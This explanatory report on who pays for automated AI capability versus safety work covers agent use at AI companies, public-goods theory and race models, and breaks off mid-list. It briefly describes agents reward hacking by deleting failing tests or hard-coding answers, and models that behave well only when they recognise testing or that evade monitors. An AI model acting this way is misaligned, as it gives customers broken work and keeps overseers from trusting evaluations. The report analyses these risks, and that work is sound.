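# Commercial Demand for Automating AI Capability Work and AI Safety Work

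## What is being bought, and who might pay for it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, calling online services or editing files, whereas a chatbot only answers. Businesses buy agents to write software and handle paperwork. AI developers also use them to work on AI itself. Some of that work makes the next system more capable, and some makes systems safer, for instance by testing them for dangerous behaviour. Both kinds of work require researchers and computing power, so both need someone willing to pay for them.

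Customers have obvious reasons to pay for a more capable agent, but their reasons to pay for a safer one depend on the kind of safety. They will probably pay to keep an agent from wrecking their own files. It is much less clear that they will pay to find out how a model would behave in a situation nobody has tested. If money reaches capability work more easily than safety work, agents may make AI systems powerful faster than they make them safe. Whether this is happening is an open question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not capture it.

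### What agents do inside AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both published figures on their own use of agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, according to Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, which Business Standard covered in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday across the company's research organisation.

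OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, most of the work was writing code for research and infrastructure. Every category has grown since then, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remains a very small part of the work. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

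So agents do much of the work, but people still choose most of it. It is harder to say how much this speeds up progress. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Employees with the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. One employee's output is not the same as a company's rate of progress, but the gap between the two figures is large enough to justify caution about self-reports.

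### Capability work and safety work

Capability automation means using AI systems to do the work that makes models more capable or products more useful. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, which connects customers' software to Claude. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

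Another capability job is making training code run faster. Anthropic gives each Claude model it releases the same exercise, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic acknowledges that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean that real training now runs 52 times faster.

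Safety automation means using AI systems to do alignment research, safety testing and monitoring, and to fix dangerous behaviour. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. One open problem is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

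Anthropic gave this problem to a team of Claude agents. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran tests, shared findings and closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and for roughly $18,000 of computing. The result is impressive but has two large qualifications. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. For many safety problems, nobody knows how to measure progress with a numerical score.

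Monitoring is a more routine safety job. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports figures from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Around 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Hiring people to do all of that screening would cost too much.

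Some jobs are both capability work and safety work. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether the program works. The agent can fix the program, but it can also delete the failing test or add a special case that just returns the expected answer. Either shortcut is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Customers want this stopped because it leaves them with broken software, and safety researchers because an agent that games a test of billing software might also game a test for dangerous behaviour. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives this worry some support, stating that models now more commonly exploit loopholes in evaluations.

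Anthropic's automated code reviewer is another mixed case. It checks each proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that such reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Customers want fewer outages, and checking machine-written code is also a safety measure.

OpenAI optimistically concludes from this overlap that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher. That is plausible as a claim about skills, but it leaves open who will assign the agents to safety work and pay for the hours. OpenAI also cautions that nobody can assume safety will keep pace.

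### The possible payers

A paying customer here means anyone who pays for a result. The most familiar kind is the individual user, who pays a subscription and gets finished work. Users care about safety mostly when a failure would spoil that work or harm them directly.

An enterprise buyer pays for labour at a larger scale and has more to lose. It also spends staff time on supervision. *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, in Business Today, describes an Anthropic study of the company's own workforce in which agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Agents that can safely be left alone free up staff time, so a firm in this position has a commercial reason to pay for reliability, meaning how consistently an agent does its assigned task without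 unwanted side effects.

Insurers benefit from safety because it means fewer and smaller claims, so they may fund or demand assurance, which is the testing, auditing and certification that give an outside party grounds to trust a system. Insurers' interest is limited to the losses their policies cover.

Governments buy agents for their own offices, and they also pay for results that no single buyer would order, such as the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain initiated the report, staff of the UK's AI Security Institute served in its secretariat, and anyone can read it for free. Governments get better-informed policy for their money, and they can also use the law to make others pay.

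Philanthropists pay for results that earn them no income. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, donors fund METR, which accepts no compensation for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The donors get an outside view of companies that otherwise describe themselves, but they cannot insist on one, since METR saw Anthropic's data at Anthropic's invitation.

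The most important payer may be the developer itself. Business Standard reports that in April 2026 the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, exceeded its monthly personnel expenses (excluding stock-based pay) for the first time. Anthropic gives a commercial reason for devoting so much computing to itself: the gains compound, each version of Claude helps to build the next, and the company strengthens its lead. Anthropic also uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, and it expects its investments in safety techniques to let it "responsibly realise substantially more leverage from Claude" in developing models. On this account, safety is partly an input to capability work. A developer will invest in safety until it can use its own agents with confidence, which may or may not be enough to keep everyone else safe.

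### When a safety problem finds a customer

Three terms from economics help explain why there may be nobody willing to pay for a valuable result. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can exclude those who do not pay. Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can capture as income.

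Secrecy is one way to raise that share. Boston 25 News reports that after METR's review, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would not disclose exactly what was driving its speedup, partly because the information was "commercially sensitive". A company can also keep a safety method secret, but then the method protects people only from that company's models. If the company publishes the method, competitors get it for free. Published alignment research is therefore much like a public good, which is the starting point for the economic theory of the subject.

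These ideas suggest four conditions under which a safety problem should find a paying customer. They are a working test, not an established result.

1. Visibility: the payer can see the failure.
2. Incidence: the loss falls on the payer.
3. Measurability: a purchase measurably reduces the failure.
4. Survivability: the payer can survive the loss and learn from it.

Firms don't budget for failures they cannot see, and they may ignore failures they can see if others bear the cost. Measurability matters because a buyer who cannot tell a working safeguard from a useless one has no reason to pay more for the working one. Survivability is easier to overlook. Buyers mostly learn what protection is worth by being harmed without it, which requires that some buyers survive the harm.

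When an agent deletes its customer's files, the customer usually notices, often within the hour. The customer bears the loss, and the vendor loses business when the customer leaves. A buyer can compare products by counting deletions per thousand tasks, with and without a safeguard such as a rule that the agent must ask before deleting anything. Most firms survive the loss, and other firms can read about incidents that have already happened. The problem meets all four conditions, so we should expect people to sell solutions to it. However, the cheapest solution may be a backup, which restores the files but doesn't make the agent less likely to delete them.

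If a model behaves well only while it is being tested, a buyer can hardly detect the problem, because the buyer would look for it with a test and the model would pass. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real-world deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models' awareness of being evaluated is more common than the company believes.

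Measurability fails for the same reason. Suppose a vendor sells a training method and shows that bad behaviour in tests fell from 5% to zero. The method may have removed the behaviour or made the model better at recognising tests, and the buyer sees the same number either way. Incidence and survivability depend on the size of the failure. If the model merely does sloppy work after testing, the customer bears the loss and recovers. If the failure is catastrophe-relevant, meaning it could cause harm on the scale of a society, most of the loss falls on people who bought nothing, and there may be no later chance to apply the lesson.

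Developers can also observe models outside tests. Anthropic's monitors check what agents do in real work, and a lapse there would count as visible. This helps with actions that a monitor can recognise as bad, but less with a model that behaves well until it has a better opportunity to misbehave. A donor, a government or a worried developer may still fund work that fails the test, and a law may shift the loss onto someone who can prevent it. But failing the test suggests that ordinary sales alone will not fund the work.

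Both verdicts rest on reasoning about the cases, and evidence could overturn them. Economic theory can show which incentives follow from a set of assumptions, but not whether the assumptions hold. Company accounts show what a firm earned and spent, but seldom why, and the operating figures published with them may not have been checked by anyone outside the firm. For example, Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes Anthropic's own warning that third parties have not independently verified several of its metrics. In research records, a small share of computing need not mean a small effort, since safety research can take a lot of time and little computing. Studies of buyers reveal what people say they worry about, and sometimes what they do, but people who report a worry may not pay for a product that addresses it. Case reports establish that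 a failure can happen and how people responded, but not how often it happens. A market transaction proves that somebody paid, but not whether the buyer wanted the safety technology, the staff or the customer list. Legal records show who is formally required to pay for which harms, but court decisions arrive late and cover only the disputes that reach a court. Controlled experiments are the best evidence of cause and effect, such as whether fixing a visible fault also fixes a hidden one, but they cover only the models and faults that the experimenters chose, and a deployed system may differ from both.

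## Theory: alignment research as a public good

When an AI developer publishes a new method of safety training, competitors can use it for little more than the cost of running the training. The competitors' customers get safer models, and people who have never bought an AI product get some protection from AI failures. The developer pays for all of the research but receives only part of the benefit, mostly through its own sales.

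Economists would therefore expect markets to supply too little alignment research. Each developer gains when others invest in safety but would rather let the others pay. This is free-riding, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists among the barriers to safety measures that would benefit everyone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the incentive to invest is even weaker when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

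The argument does not cover all safety work. A developer will pay if it can charge for the result, or if its own share of the benefit covers the cost.

### How much research would be efficient

The marginal benefit of a good is the value of one more unit, and its marginal cost is the cost of producing that unit. Only one person can eat a given slice of bread, so only that person's marginal benefit matters. *Pure and Impure Public Goods* explains that ordinary markets produce the efficient amount of such a good, which is the amount at which the buyer's marginal benefit equals the marginal cost.

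A safety method is different because everyone can use it at once. Its marginal benefit is the sum of what it is worth to each person. With n people, efficient supply requires:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

*Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis when the taxes funding the good do not distort people's choices. Real taxes usually do, so a government would also have to count the damage from that distortion.

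A profit-seeking developer stops much sooner. If it is number 1 on the list, it stops where MB₁ = MC and ignores the benefits from MB₂ onwards.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a safety result costs 10 to produce. Once published, it is worth 4 to each of five developers and 100 to everyone else. A capability result also costs 10 and earns its owner 15.

The safety result is worth 5 × 4 + 100 = 120, so producing it at a cost of 10 would make the world better off by 110. But a developer that pays for it alone gets only 4, and so loses 6. If it spends the 10 on the capability result instead, it gains 5. All five developers will therefore choose capability, even if they are careful, think long-term and know that the safety result is worth 120.

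Now let the developers share the cost of the safety result equally.

| Developers who pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | (none) |

If all five pay, each spends 2 and gets 4, a better return per unit spent than the capability result offers. But only three need to pay. A developer that expects three others to pay does better by staying out, because it gets 4 without spending anything. If every developer reasons this way, nobody pays. One solution is a contract that takes effect only when all five sign. Each developer then gains a net 2 by signing and nothing by refusing.

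*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar problem in a mathematical model of an AI supply chain. One provider sells access to its AI system to several competing businesses, and the provider's safety training reduces accidents for all of them. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, so they will pay a higher fee for a safer system. However, the provider negotiates with each business separately and keeps only part of the extra value, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry, even though the businesses would collectively be willing to pay for more.

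Some proposals would have developers fund safety research together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that leading developers coordinate on safety research, partly to avoid racing, which the next section covers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) suggests that a government could achieve something similar by making AI firms insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. This would in effect force the firms into a joint venture on safety research. It would leave out a good deal of alignment research, however, because insurers, as the paper concedes, will not fund speculative new techniques that have no bearing on their policyholders' existing products.

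Cost-sharing also has a limit, since it works only when the result is worth more to the developers as a group than it costs. In the example, the result is worth 20 to the five developers together and costs 10. If it cost 30, it would still leave the world better off by 90, but the developers would refuse to pay even as a group, because they don't count the 100 that goes to everyone else. Any safety result that costs between 20 and 120 needs money from outside the industry, or a law that makes the industry take the 100 into account.

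### Why innovators keep so little

The example simply assumes that a developer gets 4 out of 120. The economics of innovation offers reasons to think that small shares are normal. In the classic treatment, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) argues that a free market will underinvest in research of every kind, for three reasons.

Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure against its failure, because a researcher with such insurance would have less reason to succeed. Its product is also hard to own. In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal resists heat. Anyone who uses the metal for that purpose uses the finding, and so does an inventor who goes on to test chemically related metals, but no workable patent law could charge them all. Staff also take knowledge with them when they change employers. A finding costs the same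 to produce whether one firm uses it or a thousand do, so any price above the cost of passing it on excludes somebody who could have used it at no loss to anyone.

Selling knowledge directly is difficult too. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. This problem would be severe for a company selling a new alignment method, because competitors would want to see how the method works before buying it, and the explanation may be most of what they need. Arrow suggests that buyers might use the average past value of similar information as a guide. That average is a poor guide in a young field where buyers often cannot tell whether past methods worked, for example because some models recognise when they are being tested.

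Arrow expects the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, whose results serve mainly as inputs to further research. Much alignment research fits that description. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* likewise concludes that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory safety research, because such research has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to others. The paper infers this from the character of the work and does not measure the shortfall.

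Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated the profits that American firms made by capturing the returns from their innovations. He concluded that these profits were "only a miniscule fraction of the social returns" from technological advance. His estimate covers the whole non-farm business economy and its major industries, so it does not show the exact share that an AI developer keeps. But it suggests that 4 out of 120 is not an absurd guess.

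Arrow proposed that the government, or another body not governed by profit and loss, finance research. He admitted that such a body would struggle to decide how much to spend, and thought it could at best extrapolate from past rates of return. This helps little with research meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no past returns to extrapolate from.

### Why capability research attracts money anyway

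One objection to Arrow's argument is that capability research also leaks, yet companies spend enormous sums on it. If leakage alone were enough to stop companies from funding alignment research, it should have stopped them from funding capability research too.

Secrecy is part of the answer. Arrow notes that a firm can keep a finding to itself and use it only to increase its own profits. He doubted this would help much, because the firm that owns a finding may not be the one best placed to exploit it. A leading AI developer usually is well placed, since it has the models, the data centres and the customers. Anthropic declined to disclose what was driving its research speedup for this sort of reason.

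A developer can keep a safety method secret too, but it gains less from secrecy. In the worked example, secrecy eliminates the 16 that the other four developers would have received and much of the 100, since the public stays exposed to those developers' models. The method's owner still gets about 4. It might get more if it could advertise a safer product, but customers would have to trust that the secret method works.

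Secrets eventually leak, so a result's value to its owner also depends on how much it earns before competitors catch up. Suppose the capability result earns 5 per quarter and competitors need three quarters to catch up. The owner earns 15 in that time. Some alignment research, such as a method for supervising systems more capable than people, will be most valuable much later, when such systems are in wide use. Competitors may have learned the method by then.

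The third advantage is computing power, or compute. A competitor that copies a capability method still needs chips to train and run the improved model, and chips are scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement in its stock-market filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded the available capacity. A developer with many chips can therefore earn more from a capability result than a competitor that knows the same result but has fewer chips.

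Still, secrecy, lead time and compute are only part of the explanation. If Nordhaus is right, innovators in general keep very little of the value they create, and they innovate anyway. A firm has reason to innovate when the amount it keeps exceeds the cost, even if that amount is a small share of the total value. In the example, the developer keeps one-thirtieth of the value of the safety result. At the same rate, a capability result worth 450 to the world would earn its owner 15, so the owner would be willing to pay 10 for it.

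Capability and alignment research may therefore spill over to competitors equally and still differ in how much of their benefit the developer can charge for. The people who benefit from a more capable model are mostly its users, who can be charged, but many of the people who benefit from averting a catastrophe are not the developer's customers, so it has no way to bill them.

### Which parts of AI safety are public goods

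"AI safety" covers many activities, and not all of them have this problem. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) try to classify them in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The paper comes mainly from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford.

A public good is neither rival nor excludable. A good is rival if using it leaves less for others, and excludable if its supplier can shut out people who don't pay. A satellite network is excludable but not rival, so economists call it a club good. Ocean fish stocks are rival but not excludable.

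Blomquist and colleagues find that most of the knowledge from safety research behaves like a public good. They say much the same of testing frameworks, safety protocols and incident response procedures, since one organisation can adopt them without leaving less for others. They expect knowledge of new techniques to spread through the field eventually, partly because AI researchers have a tradition of publishing openly, although a company may use intellectual property law to restrict a technique for a while.

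The inputs to safety research, however, are rival and excludable: compute, research funding and specialised talent. Funders of safety research must therefore pay market prices for inputs and, in many cases, give away the results.

They also observe that some safety work is hard to separate from capability work. Monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate, but technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising highly capable systems tend to make models more useful as well. A developer therefore has more reason to fund this second kind of work, but also more reason to keep the results private. Blomquist and colleagues see the same danger among governments, which may refuse to share safety advances that carry a strategic advantage.

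Their analysis is conceptual. It ends with a list of research questions and does not measure the undersupply of safety. It also moves rather quickly from the claim that others could share a tool to the claim that the tool is a public good. A test suite becomes non-excludable only once its owner publishes it, and until then the owner can choose to withhold it.

### Safety work that a supplier can sell

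Some suppliers choose to charge. A classifier is a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs, for example to block requests for help with weapons, and a monitoring service watches what a customer's agents do. The owner of either can run it on its own servers and sell access without revealing how it works. These are club goods. A later section covers what buyers have paid for security products of this kind.

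In Tsoy's model, a market can spend freely on safety that benefits only the buyer while neglecting safety that everyone shares. Businesses that buy access to the AI system can give it further safety training for their own purposes, and only the business that pays for this training benefits from it. Competition generally drives them to do more of it than would maximise the industry's profits, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. The provider's own safety training, which all the buyers share, may fall short in the same market. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result does not mean that businesses do too much safety work from the public's point of view.

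A sufficiently large developer might even pay on its own for the shared kind. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the term "privileged group" for actors that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. They have powerful states in mind, but the logic also applies to companies. If one developer had all the business of the five in the worked example, the safety result would be worth 20 to it, so it would pay the cost of 10. If the benefit is proportional to market share, any developer with more than half the market would do the same.

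Published safety research may also benefit a company in ways other than sales, such as by helping it recruit researchers or reassure regulators. If these benefits raised the company's own gain from 4 to 11, it would fund the research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that developers would find it in their own interest to share some safety research widely.

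AI companies do publish safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts 31 papers on improving the human feedback used to train models, published by a selection of companies between January 2022 and July 2024. That is more than the simplest version of the theory predicts. However, the main technique in this area trains a model to give answers that human raters find helpful, which customers also want. The count fits the view that companies publish safety work when it serves them, but it does not establish their motives.

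None of this makes a developer count the benefit to others. A dominant developer that pays for every safety result worth more to it than the result costs will still turn down one that costs 30, is worth 20 to the developer and is worth 100 to everyone else.

### Does cheap research labour solve the problem?

If AI agents can do alignment research, its cost may fall so far that it no longer matters who pays. Suppose agents cut the cost of both results in the example from 10 to 1. A developer will then pay for a safety result that is worth 4 to it, even without help, so automation solves the problem for that result.

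Cheaper research does not lead developers to fund every valuable safety result. If a result costs 1 and is worth 0.5 to each developer and 100 to everyone else, no developer will pay for it alone. Lower costs let each developer fund more safety work, but they give the developer no new reason to care about benefits to other people.

Tsoy's formulas make the point more precisely. While the businesses still do some safety training of their own, the provider's investment is

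n = (m · s · ρ · λ / λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

Here m is the number of businesses, and s is the share of the extra value that the provider captures. ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's training data carries over to the businesses' tasks. A unit of safety data costs a business λ and the provider λₚ. Setting s to 1 in the same formula gives the level that is best for the industry, so the provider supplies a fraction s^(1/(1−ρ)) of that level. If s and ρ are both one half, the fraction is a quarter.

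Neither cost appears in the fraction. If only the provider's costs fall, it does more safety training, but still a quarter of what the industry would want at the new prices. If automation cuts the businesses' costs by the same proportion, λ/λₚ stays the same and the provider does no more than before. The whole increase comes from businesses doing more safety training for themselves, which is work that already had a paying customer.

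Compute is a further obstacle, because agents need chips to run on. Gan treats safety research, capability research and customer service as three uses of a single stock of compute, so chips assigned to one are unavailable to the others. If each result costs 1, the safety result returns 4 to the developer and the capability result returns 15. A developer will fund both if it has chips to spare, and will otherwise put capability first. Gan's model also assumes that safety knowledge grows with the *share* of compute that safety research receives, not the amount. If that is right, adding chips will not speed up safety research unless somebody raises its share of them, and in the model a regulator makes that decision, not a customer.

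Cheaper inputs could even reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) shows that when developers' input prices fall, the effect on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with additional compute. Nobody knows which is the case for alignment research in general. Anthropic's experiment with a team of Claude agents is encouraging, but agents may be least helpful on safety problems that nobody knows how to score.

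*Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* (Tassey, 2005) distinguishes between industries underinvesting by doing too little research and by doing the wrong mix. Automation will probably increase the amount of safety research, but there is little reason to expect it to correct the mix, because the developer still decides what its agents work on and still keeps the same share of the benefit.

Automation should, however, make it cheaper for someone else to correct the mix of capability and safety work. A donor or government with 10 to spend could buy one safety result at the old cost of 10, or ten at the new cost of 1, including results that no developer would fund. The outside funder would need access to capable agents and the compute to run them, and would have to compete with developers to buy that compute.

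## Theory: models of firms that choose between speed and safety

Safety work costs a developer money and can also delay its next model, because it takes researchers and chips that could have brought that model out sooner. A rival may overtake the developer while it is still testing. Economists have begun to model this choice, and their answers depend largely on whether they assume that safety slows a firm down or helps it sell.

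### A race to be first

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, which is worth a great deal. Safety slows the firm down but lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, which the paper calls doom. Doom hurts every firm, including those that have left the race, no matter which firm causes it.

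In this model, spreading the industry's resources over more firms leads each firm to put a larger share of what it has into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and doom becomes more likely.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows why this can happen. Each of n firms has one unit of resources. It puts x into speed and 1 − x into safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the total speed, and if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability x. A safe win pays 1, and anything else pays 0. If S is the combined speed of a firm's rivals, the firm can expect

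u = x(1 − x) / (x + S)

The firm does best where a little more speed neither raises nor lowers u. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − 2x)(x + S) = x(1 − x)

In a symmetric equilibrium, every firm chooses the same x and none can gain by changing its choice alone. S is then (n − 1)x, and the condition simplifies to

n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x, so x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

Every firm chooses x, so the risk of disaster is x whichever firm wins. This risk is 33% with two firms and 44% with five. It approaches 50% as more firms enter but never reaches it, because a very reckless firm that won would usually destroy its own prize.

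The risk rises with n because extra speed raises a firm's chance of winning proportionally more when it has more rivals. A firm with one equal rival already has half the total speed, so becoming 10% faster raises its chance of winning by about 5%. With four equal rivals, the same speedup raises its chance by about 8%. The speedup adds the same danger in both cases, so the firm with four rivals accepts more danger.

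### Racing at a loss

In the example so far, no firm can expect to lose, because the worst outcome pays 0. Now suppose every firm loses 1 in a disaster, the same amount it would gain from a safe win. The same steps give x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1), and each firm's expected payoff is (1 − x)/n − x.

| Number of firms | Risk if a disaster costs only the prize | Risk if it also costs every firm 1 | Expected payoff to each firm in the costlier case |
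|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 43% | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 44% | 29% | −0.14 |

With five firms racing, each expects to lose 0.14 and would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that quits alone does worse than if it stays in, because the other four still cause a disaster 27% of the time. It then expects to lose 0.27 and has no chance of the prize.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar turning point, which they call a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from AGI in markets below this size, but in larger markets they race even though they expect to lose. In an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda gives the same reason: a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some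 AI executives publicly warn of disaster while spending billions on development, though they may instead think that AGI is dangerous but worth building on balance.

The critical size also matters for automation, because agents that do research are a resource for the firm that runs them. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. Below the critical size, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers spend some of them on safety, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. If the model is right, cheap research labour could either raise or lower the risk, even if agents are equally good at capability and safety research.

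### Why commitments and common rules can help

A rule that slows every firm equally leaves their chances of winning unchanged. Suppose two firms race and a disaster would lose them only the prize. Without a rule, each firm chooses a speed of 0.33 and expects a payoff of 0.33. If a rule holds both to a speed of 0.1, each still wins half the time, but the risk of disaster falls from 33% to 10% and each firm's expected payoff rises to 0.45.

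Without enforcement, each firm has a reason to break the promise. If one firm keeps to 0.1, the other does best by secretly choosing about 0.23. The firm that cheats then expects 0.54, and the honest firm expects 0.27. Each firm has a further reason to cheat if it suspects that the other will.

A firm can sometimes gain by restraining itself, provided its rival believes it will. If one firm irrevocably commits to 0.28, its rival's best reply falls from 0.33 to 0.32, because a slower opponent is easier to beat. The committed firm's expected payoff rises from 0.333 to 0.337, and its rival's rises more, to 0.363. The risk falls from 33% to 30%.

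Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that credible commitments can help and, in some settings, leave every participant better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide regulation out of self-interest, because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors.

The example assumes that arriving early has no value except for beating rivals. The best rule for all firms would then be to move as slowly as possible, which is absurd if AGI could cure diseases. The example also assumes that firms are identical and choose once, without watching one another, and that safety always takes resources away from speed. It leaves out customers, who might prefer the safer product. The percentages follow from the chosen formulas and do not estimate any real risk.

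*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a richer model to estimate the gap between racing and a common rule. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than the rule would.

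Gan acknowledges that these figures deserve little weight as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing labs put half their computing power into research. The model is more useful for comparing scenarios. If the labs keep racing but a rule makes each devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, up from 5%, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. If the model is even roughly right, a paying customer for safety research would help but would not make up for racing.

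Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. Labs would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead of the others. The secrecy that makes capability research profitable therefore also helps keep the race going. In practice, publication is delayed and incomplete, and it would also reach foreign rivals.

### How well the race results hold up

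In other models, competition can also make firms reckless, but the details differ, including whether more firms make things worse. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone once it crosses an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes the players *less* reckless. Polborn also developed the AGI race model with two other economists, so the results differ because of the models' assumptions, not because of rival schools of thought. Policymakers should probably not break up or merge AI companies based on either model.

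Models also differ on whether fear of catastrophe slows firms down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when players deploy, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. In the invented example, a firm can make its own win safer by slowing down, so it slows down more when the disaster would be worse, and the risk with five firms falls from 44% to 29%. Whether a worse catastrophe slows a developer down therefore depends largely on whether it believes its own caution reduces the risk.

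Whether rival firms can agree to pause depends on how quickly each can see what the other does. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and models a race between two firms. Once the risk is high relative to the profits from further development, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at a bounded level of technology, provided both firms are rational and know it. If each finds out only after a very long delay, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining.

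*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a somewhat more hopeful conclusion. It shows that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to go slowly now, because a firm that speeds up would later lose the benefit of its rival's restraint.

Competition can also delay products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, but that firms may also delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments. A company that waits for others to discover the hazards may look responsible when it is only trying to save money.

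### Safety that customers pay for

Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain is the strongest formal case that markets will pay for safety. In its central example, competing travel agencies use an AI chatbot that saves labour but may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. If it does, the agency loses reputation or is fined.

Events happen in a fixed order:

1. An AI provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
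2. It negotiates an access fee with each business separately.
3. Each business decides how much further safety training to do on its own copy.
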